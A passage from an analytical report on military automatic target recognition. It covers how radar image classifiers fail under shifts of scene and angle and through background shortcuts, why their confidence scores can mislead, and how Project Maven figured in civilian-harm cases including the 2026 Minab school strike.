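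A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low scores, even though the scene test leaves fewer than 20,000 training images, compared with 68,000 in the random split. When Shaya repeated the experiment, a ConvNeXt network trained on the two open scenes had enough examples to correctly identify 96.8% of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but it identified only 22.8% in the new scenes.

Accuracy falls gradually as the radar's angle moves away from those used in training. In Liu and colleagues' test, ConvNeXt, trained at 15°, scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Shaya gave every model the same number of images, 230 per vehicle type, and changed only the angles at which the radar had taken them. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For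 a test at 60°, training at 45° alone gave 41.6%, while training at 15°, 30° and 45° together gave 36.7%, because two thirds of the images then came from less useful angles. Collecting more images at every angle might give a different result, but Shaya did not test this.

### How much of the score comes from the background

A model can identify a vehicle correctly from the ground around it. If every T-62 in the training images stands on damp grass and every lorry on dry grass, the model can tell them apart by the grass alone. According to Shaya's account of earlier work, the German researchers Schumacher and Rosenbach reported in 2004 that several ATR methods scored highly on MSTAR because the ground was the same in training and test images. Belloni and colleagues later found that a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they deleted the vehicle from the images, and to 33% when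 they deleted the surrounding ground.

Deleting part of an image also produces a kind of picture the network was not trained on, which may account for some of the loss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. They treated the vehicle, its shadow and the background as the players. For each region, they measured how much the score for the correct class changed when they added it to every combination of the others, and took a weighted average. Across eight networks, the background contributed between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy, a small ConvNeXt at 98.2%, also relied most on the background and least on the vehicle.

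Networks trained on MSTAR rely on the background partly because each vehicle type has its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and this ratio is nearly the same in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised the ratio, the background contributed a smaller share to the networks' classifications. The largest networks still relied heavily on the ground's texture, which randomising the ratio does not change.

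Shaya retrained networks on images with a region blanked out, so that training and test images matched. With the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel MSTAR image removed, a network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the tips of long shadows in the remaining frame rather than from the ground. On ATRNet-STAR, the figure was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing, so new data from several scenes had not stopped networks from using the background to recognize vehicles. SARATR-X might be expected to have learned more about vehicles from its radar images, but it scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt when the vehicle was removed.

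The same background can lower accuracy in new scenes. Networks trained only on the background got 75.6% right in the scenes they had trained on and 6.9% in new ones. In new scenes, ConvNeXt got 30.8% right with the outer part of the image blanked out and 22.8% with the whole image. Accuracy fell sharply in new scenes in both Shaya's study and Liu and colleagues'. But Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and the two studies rank ConvNeXt and SARATR-X in opposite orders in new scenes, so differences of a few points between models are weak evidence that one is better.

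Background cannot be the whole explanation, since 30.8% is still very low. Trees and walls also hide parts of the vehicle or add echoes on top of it, and blanking out the surroundings does not fix this. But Shaya's experiment may understate the harm the background does. Its "vehicle only" images were squares 80 pixels a side, while the typical box around a vehicle measured 45, so about two thirds of each square was still ground.

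The scene test is mostly a covariate shift, like Maven's trouble with images of Ukraine, and adding images from the new scenes would probably help. But the shortcut makes the drop in accuracy hard to anticipate, because a model that has learned to recognize the field can get the same standard score as one that has learned to recognize the vehicle.

### A forced choice among known classes

All these tests at least offered the model the right answer. Suppose instead that a model knows only three classes, tank, truck and artillery, and receives an image of a school bus. It first computes a raw score for each class, say 1 for tank, 4 for truck and 0.5 for artillery. A standard final step called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

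p(class i) = e^(score i) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3))

| Class | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| Truck | 4 | 54.60 | 92.6% |
| Artillery | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8% |
| Sum | | 58.97 | 100% |

The output is "truck, 93%". The probabilities for truck, tank and artillery must add up to 100%, so none is left for "something else". The 93% means only that truck fits much better than the other two, and it may still be a poor fit.

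If 10 were subtracted from every score, the scores would be −9, −6 and −9.5, which might indicate that the object resembles none of the three classes. The probabilities would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It discards their overall level, which some methods use to reject unknown classes. A rule that accepts every label with a probability above 90% would accept the label given to the bus. Calibration would not prevent this error. Even if the model's 93% answers were right 93% of the time on tanks, trucks and artillery, they would be wrong every time for buses.

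Engineers can add a class called "other". Pulella and colleagues did something similar for aircraft, training their models on patches of airport and eight rarer aircraft types as examples of what to ignore. An "other" class works for the kinds of object in its training examples. If those include bulldozers and sheds but no buses, the model's "other" score for a bus is also a guess.

Shaya found a related effect among vehicles that the model had been trained to recognize. In one experiment, a network trained on images at 15° and none at 60° correctly identified 22.4% of vehicles at 60°. Shaya then added 60° training images of 30 of the 40 types, keeping the number of images per type constant. Accuracy at 60° on the other ten types fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types. These made up about 98% of its errors on the ten types, compared with about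 three quarters if the errors had been random. Shaya's explanation is that the network learned to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. It identified those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user might reasonably have thought that it worked at that angle.

Shaya calls such errors confident, but the experiment recorded only which type the network chose, so the results do not show how many wrong answers a threshold on the confidence score would have stopped. Shaya's proposed remedy does not need a confidence score. The radar's angle is normally known, so a system could compare it with the angles of the nearest training images of each candidate type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A weapon operating without an analyst would have to hold fire instead. The rule would not help with the school bus, because it checks only how well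 the training data cover the types on the list.

### Choosing which conditions to test

Evaluators start from a list of variables. Wise and colleagues sort those in MSTAR into target (type, version, turret position, added equipment), sensing (depression angle, noise) and environment. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds new target categories, different sensors and deliberate jamming to the conditions a system should withstand. The simplest plan is to test every combination of values, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types, 5 scenes, 4 depression angles, 2 bands and 4 polarisations, with an azimuth every 5°, give 460,800 combinations. That is nearly five times the number of distinct images in the dataset, and adding variables such as turret position or mud on the side panels would multiply it again.

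Evaluators therefore test a sample of conditions. Liu and colleagues' extended settings change one condition each, which shows what causes a drop in performance but leaves out combinations of changes. A drone sent to a new town will probably encounter an unfamiliar scene, angle and vehicle variant together. The AdaptSAPS test set from Wise and colleagues comes closer to these conditions, with ten simulated missions of 120 images that vary the targets, the clutter, the lookalike objects and the proportion of targets. Its "target-poor" mission still has targets in 30% of the images. A first filter has already picked these images out of larger scenes, which raises the proportion, but a real search could easily produce one target in hundreds of alarms. Even the mission labelled "hard" uses only angles from 15° to 17° and no turned turrets.

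The weights that evaluators give to the conditions can matter as much as the choice of conditions. ConvNeXt scored 96.0% on the random split and 16.5% in new scenes. Its average score is 88% if nine in ten images come from familiar conditions, and 56% if half do. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR*, set out to build a distribution of "real world" conditions that would supply such weights, though any such distribution for a future war is a forecast.

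Simulated images also let evaluators take more samples where they expect problems. In *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*, Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024) varied azimuth and depression angle and controlled how well the training conditions represented the test conditions. Sampling with knowledge of the conditions measured the remaining gap more efficiently than sampling without it, particularly when the gap was small. However, simulated images differ from real radar images, and a simulation can vary only the conditions its programmers included.

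Who chooses the samples also matters. Ross and Mossing, who evaluated MSTAR, counted independence among the critical aspects of their work (*MSTAR evaluation*, 1999). Public test images weaken this independence because any team can adjust its method until its score rises. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of SAR recognition studies still use MSTAR. Some of the 99% scores on it may therefore reflect decades of adjustment to the same images.

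Evaluators can include only variables that someone has thought of, however they sample. Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016) acknowledged part of this problem in models that predict ATR performance. Such models take some conditions as explicit inputs, in less detail than they vary in reality, and represent others only as latent distributions. But a modeller must suspect that a condition exists before including it even as a latent distribution.

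The grass in MSTAR shows how a dataset can contain an unsuspected clue to a vehicle's identity. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, so the background seemed constant. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and moisture of vegetation all affect its radar echoes, and these could have differed from one vehicle's spot to the next. The details needed to confirm this explanation are not public. Wise and colleagues told users of AdaptSAPS not to exploit the place and time recorded with each image, which would have been cheating, and assumed that it made no significant difference whether an image came from the Alabama or the Florida collection. Their rule barred users from identifying a vehicle by its recorded location, but a network could still pick up information about the ground from the pixels.

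## Project Maven and the Air Force test of 2021

Shaya could count how many vehicles a network misidentified at each radar angle, because the images and their correct labels were public. Armed forces rarely publish comparable results for their own targeting software. Most of what outsiders know comes from officers' remarks, journalists' interviews and investigations of strikes.

### One missile at an angle, several from above

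In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a failed test of an experimental target-recognition program. The news site Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well at first, on data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, though its confidence was 90%.

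The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much each contributed to the loss. The angle alone could plausibly explain much of it, as it did in the controlled radar experiments. But Simpson's 25% is a round number from a spoken remark, too rough to compare closely with those experiments.

Simpson blamed the Air Force for choosing the wrong training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls this kind of failure brittleness, and told Defense One that it arises when the data contain too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones.

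Simpson's explanation accounts for the program's low accuracy better than for its high confidence. With more viewpoints in the training data, the program would have worked in more situations. In other situations it might well have kept reporting high confidence scores, as the three-class model did when it labelled a school bus a truck.

### Why the false confidence is worse

Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its errors, and an example shows why. Suppose the program flags 1,000 objects and 250 of them are missiles. If it gives each object a score of about 25%, officers can treat the detections as leads that need checking, and a rule requiring a score of at least 80% before anyone considers an attack will exclude them all. If it gives each object a score of 90%, all 1,000 meet that threshold, including the 750 errors.

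A false score also misleads an analyst who correctly combines it with other evidence. Suppose the analyst receives an intercepted radio message that is three times as likely if there is a missile as if there isn't. If the analyst starts from the program's 90% (odds of 9 to 1), the message raises the probability to 96% (27 to 1). If the analyst starts from the true 25% (1 to 3), the message raises it only to 50% (1 to 1).

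The testers could calculate the 25% accuracy rate because they knew where the missiles were. A unit in the field does not know that, and the system's confidence score may be its only indication of accuracy at the time. If accuracy drops from 90% to 25% while the score stays at 90%, the unit will not see the drop on the screen.

Users sometimes notice bad detections. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. They were watching drone video themselves, so they could presumably see when a detection was wrong. Errors are harder to notice in an unfamiliar satellite image, or with only a few seconds to look.

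### Maven's models and the Maven Smart System

Maven is the name of both a set of image-recognition models and the platform that displays their output. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage, and its models find and label objects in video and satellite images. The platform, called the Maven Smart System and built mainly by the company Palantir, puts those labels on a map alongside other intelligence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A detected object appears in a yellow box. The user can select it, compare the aircraft or launchers within reach and order a strike in the same program. Analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels.

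Wrong targets on this platform can therefore have causes other than image-recognition errors. Military Times (2026) cites former officials who attributed the February 2026 strike on an Iranian school to outdated data that people had supplied to Maven. Software that matches weapons to targets can also make mistakes. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in a separate Air Force experiment, AI produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while people took 16 minutes, but some of the AI's plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

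The platform's most impressive published figures concern speed. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If one label in ten were wrong at both speeds, the daily number of wrong labels would rise from 100 to 500, and people would have less time to find each one. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the software had flagged each target.

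### Who measured 60% and 84%

The best-known accuracy figures come from the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation in North Carolina that tested Maven most heavily. Its soldiers began live-fire trials in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one trial in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

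Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast built on Manson's reporting, reports that people at the corps correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60%. Unnamed experts told Manson that Maven's rate could fall as low as 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when the software was looking for a new type of object.

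Later accounts applied these numbers more broadly. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, refers to "objects" instead of tanks. Military Times gives 60% as the accuracy "overall" and less than 30% for bad conditions, and attributes both figures to Pentagon data. The podcast supports a narrower reading, in which one unit compared people and software at identifying tanks and the 30% was the experts' estimate. It does not report how many images the people and the software each saw, or whether they saw the same ones.

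Even if the figures of 60% for Maven and 84% for analysts are taken at face value, analysts may find more tanks with Maven than without it. Suppose the software scans every image and finds 60% of the tanks, and analysts then confirm 84% of those. Together they find about 50%. Analysts working alone would find 84% of the tanks in the images they had time to open, so they would do better only if they could open more than 60% of the images, which they usually can't. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day's images from the company's satellites. In snow, where Maven finds 30% of the tanks, Maven and the analysts together find about 25%, which may still be more than a few tired analysts would find alone.

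The more important number for civilians, how often the software labels a lorry a tank, is missing. It cannot be calculated from the share of tanks the software finds. Software that finds 60% of tanks might mislabel one lorry in a thousand or one in ten, and only the higher rate would fill an officer's screen with civilian vehicles.

### Jungle, snow and missing turrets

According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against dense green jungle instead of dusty yellow earth. The models also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

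| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, drone video, early Maven | Detections wrong more than half the time | Manson's book, in Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | Manson's book, in *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, people in front of jungle | 30% success | Manson's book, in *Point, click, destroy* |
| 18th Airborne Corps, tanks | About 60% correct; people 84% | Bloomberg |
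| Snow, cloud or a new type of object | As low as 30% correct | Experts speaking to Bloomberg |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the Somali figure counts errors among the objects that the software flagged, while the figures for tanks seem to count how many real tanks it recognised. The most useful comparison is between Afghanistan and the Philippines, because the reviewer compares the same kind of model in both places. The drop resembles the loss of accuracy in new scenes in the radar experiments. Reliance on the background could explain part of it, but nobody has published a test of Maven's models with the people or vehicles removed from the images.

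All these numbers may be out of date, because the Maven team retrains its models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that in the first weeks of the Russian invasion the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The team gathered more satellite pictures, retrained the models overnight on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to detect objects. Bloomberg counts more than 50 rounds of improvement to the platform in ten months. By then the 18th Airborne Corps was passing possible targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on its busiest day, according to Kraus. So retraining can correct for a covariate shift quickly when the new objects are plentiful and easy to label, as those tanks were, but the first detections after a change of theatre still come from the old model.

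CSIS states that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no new recognition rate. The US Army has announced a goal of 90% to 95% agreement between people and a different AI system, according to Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*. Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. Software that always agreed with analysts who are right 84% of the time would also be right 84% of the time, and an analyst who clicks "accept" without looking raises agreement without improving accuracy.

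Recognition on board a weapon is harder. Engineers adapted Maven's models for drones that would find and attack ships by themselves, with no analyst to reject their mistakes, and trained the models on a large set of images of Chinese vessels. Manson told Bateman that the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer but that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". She attributes some of this to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many types of drone, so recognition was not the only problem.

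### Camouflage in Ukraine

Unlike snow, camouflage is a shift that an enemy creates on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged. This is a developer's estimate from the front, with no supporting test that outsiders can check. Military Times cites Maven's 60% in support of his claim, but that figure concerns tanks in one American unit's trials, so the two results are at best loosely related.

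His estimate concerns missed targets, which are a problem for the attacker but can also endanger civilians. In the earlier example of a detector on a motorway, 32% of alarms were right. If camouflage cuts the detection rate from 95% to 45% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, only 19% are right, because the detector flags fewer soldiers but just as many civilians.

Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, which Matviyuk says is meant to avoid hitting civilians. He thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets in the open. Retraining on camouflaged vehicles may help, and the US Army is trying it with images from many environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. But an opponent who learns what the new model detects can change the camouflage again.

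### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends and blowing off Barakat's right arm. Maven's part became public only in 2026, with Manson's book. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

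The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR and never released the result.

To attribute deaths like these to distribution shift, an investigator would have to show that the software mislabelled an object because the input differed from its training data, and that someone attacked because of the label. On Shabibi's account, the label at Barisha was right, since the object was a vehicle. The deaths resulted from the commander's inference that it was a threat, and a label such as "vehicle" cannot distinguish labourers going home from fighters going to help al-Baghdadi.

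AI may still have contributed to the deaths, because without the detection the vehicle might have driven on unnoticed. Kraus describes a similar detection during another raid as an early sign of Maven's promise. An algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Better recognition gives commanders more people and vehicles to judge, and whether that protects civilians depends on how well the commanders judge them.

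### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars, which published the study in November 2026, claimed in its headline that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm". In The Intercept's edition, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a more modest claim than the headline's, and easier to defend. Maven's supporters have made large promises, such as one team member's comment to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", so it is fair to ask for evidence.

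The increase is much harder to attribute to AI, because so much else changed. The United States carried out 48 air strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, or 6 a year, according to a count cited by Common Dreams. In Donald Trump's first term it carried out 219, or about 55 a year, according to Guardian figures in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. If each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, civilian deaths per year would have risen ninefold without any AI.

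Comparing deaths per strike would remove the effect of the number of strikes but not the effect of looser rules. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven's arrival, a US drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. Members of a task force had watched live video of everyone who got into the pickup truck, and they mistook the woman and child for one adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes confused and partly inexperienced staff working under rules of engagement that the Trump White House had loosened. In early 2020, US Africa Command still acknowledged no other civilian casualties in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Even the official count of civilian deaths therefore rose from none to two after Maven arrived, and the known error was a human misreading of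 video.

Operators disconnected the early software, so the date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to its use. Distribution shift is not the most obvious explanation for the errors in Somalia either, because the team first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. If the detections were wrong more than half the time even there, the models were probably just weak.

The casualty data are also limited. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, but notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. An apparent change in the war around that time could therefore reflect the change in who recorded the data. Africa Command's own total had reached only six by 2026, according to the Guardian's figures. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that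 a wider investigation, using Airwars data on 884 air operations in four countries, linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and found the heaviest losses at night.

The case for a connection is stronger where the military confirms that it used Maven. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes in Iraq, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death links Maven to a strike that killed a civilian, but it does not show that the software mislabeled a target, since a blast can kill someone near a correctly identified one. The Pentagon still classifies the number of its strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's models supported.

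## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Maven's part in a later strike is better documented, although the Pentagon has not published its own findings. On Saturday 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The American and Israeli war against Iran had begun only hours earlier, and the children were starting their school week, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources, unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, said that the site had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, and that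 US records still classified it as military. Maven's modest accuracy at recognising tanks therefore has little bearing on this case, because the error was in a stored record.

Reports of the death toll differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian health officials put the toll above 165, as ProPublica reported, and Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults, which is fewer adults than the 26 teachers Drop Site counted.

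### From naval base to school

Satellite images show fairly well when the site's use changed. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2013–2016. According to Bloomberg's analysis, the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school still lay inside the same walled compound as the base, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of its pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from the town.

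In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor is years behind schedule. Outdated data were already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some American target data in Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

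NPR found that the attack also hit a public health clinic on the base. The clinic was walled off from the base only around 2024, and the Guard's commander-in-chief opened it in 2025, so the 2019 note could not have mentioned it. If the clinic was also still labeled as military, linking the analyst's tool to the database would have fixed only part of the problem, because the wider fault was that nobody regularly checked what the compound's buildings were for.

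The conversion of the building is well established, because anyone can buy the satellite images that show the walls and the playground. American responsibility is nearly as certain, although the United States has not publicly accepted it. Iranian state media released video of the strike and pictures of missile parts, and the weapons specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones told NPR that no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The evidence is weaker for the 2019 note and for almost everything about events inside Central Command, because it comes from anonymous sources.

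### How a wrong label passes through working software

Minab is a case of concept shift, because the correct label changed but the input did not. The input was the target record, whose coordinates and description dated from the building's military use. The building had changed visibly, so software would have received new data if it had examined recent photographs instead of only the record.

Suppose a program scores each target by multiplying the importance of the unit there, from 0 to 10, by the share of its work that a strike would stop. A naval headquarters with an importance of 9 and a share of 0.8 scores 7.2, and a fuel depot with 5 and 0.9 scores 4.5. If the building listed as the headquarters is now a school, its military value is zero, but the program still ranks it first. The multiplication is correct, so a tester who checked the ranking against the database would find no error.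 Maven's method is surely more complicated, but any method that accepts the label without checking it has the same weakness.

Officials cited by Bloomberg describe a similar sequence. The Guard's naval division was a high priority for Central Command. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

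American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, so even a small share of outdated records could have produced several wrong targets in one day. As an illustration, if one site in a thousand changed its use each year, about 7 of every 1,000 seven-year-old records would be wrong. If one in a hundred did, about 68 would be. Few of the changed sites would be schools.

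People still had to approve the strike. According to Bloomberg, the usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says confidence in the site's classification as military stayed high throughout.

A long chain of reviewers protects well only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Five independent reviewers who each miss half of all wrong targets would together miss about 3% of them. If all five rely on the same database, they will miss every target that is wrong in that database. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a similar problem when they looked for a transponder reply, because the computer had already taken its absence into account. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that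 human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Fresh images and change detection

The age of the imagery explains less about the strike than it seems to, so newer photographs may not be enough to prevent similar errors. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, but an image from about 2019 should already have shown the walls and entrances, and probably the play markings that were visible in 2018. An analyst who expected a naval base could still have mistaken the school for part of one, since it stood inside the compound's outer wall and a base could also have a football pitch.

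Change detection software, which compares two images of the same place, might have helped a reviewer who was not expecting a school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people usually review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice an anomaly, send the site for computer analysis. The software therefore looks for changes only after a person has become suspicious. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had followed this practice for Minab.

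Central Command could instead run the comparison on every target. If, again only for illustration, the software flagged 300 of 1,000 sites and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the work would take 150 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 19 analysts. That seems manageable before a war. For Minab, the software would have needed an older image from before the conversion, because images from 2019 and 2026 would have shown the same walls.

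### Public listings, expiry dates and target vetting

The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target lists with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflict. This check seems the most likely to have worked, because the listings did not come from the military's own records. It would miss schools not listed online, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school, so a conflict should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

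A database could also attach an expiry date to each label, so that planners could not use an expired label until someone had confirmed it. Something similar may already have existed. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026) that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

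CNN's account is hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Bloomberg's sources described. Perhaps the warnings reached the commanders but not the reviewers below them, or there were so many that people stopped paying attention. In either case, an expiry date that a commander can waive for a whole target list would add little to the warnings that already existed. A stricter rule could require a recent image of each site before a commander can waive its expiry date. This would take time and might spare some real bases whose records had expired, but it would have made the strike on the school less likely.

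American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting them. Vetting would have caught the error only if the people doing it had checked sources other than the records that contained the error. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

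### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce such deaths. They checked that planned targets were military sites, studied where civilians were and helped compile no-strike lists, which include schools. The Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work, according to the law professor Rebecca Crootof in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026).

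Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of the programme. According to the Los Angeles Times, staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning, so even a full team might not have seen the target list. They said such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and that it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

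Without the cuts, the odds of finding the error would probably have been better, because someone whose job is to look for schools near a target is more likely to find one than someone whose job is to confirm that the target is a base. But ten people would have had to check 100 targets each within days. Although the cuts removed a late chance to find the error, they cannot explain the wrong record itself, which had gone uncorrected for years before Hegseth took office, including when the programme was at full strength.

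Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on precision warfare and civilian harm until 2025, called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", according to The Intercept (2026). On that view, officers should have found the school through ordinary targeting work, without a specialist team.

### The dispute over AI's part

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The dispute is over how far software contributed to a decision that people approved.

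Early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public over its military use. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about AI in the Iran strikes. Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven Smart System, and Albergotti describes its role there as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, however, claims that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though even if true, this does not show that it suggested the one in Minab. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

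Albergotti's report, published by Semafor on 18 March, blamed human error for the strike, citing former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance, and probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. By their account, human analysts had missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school, or had failed to add what they knew to the database. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones.

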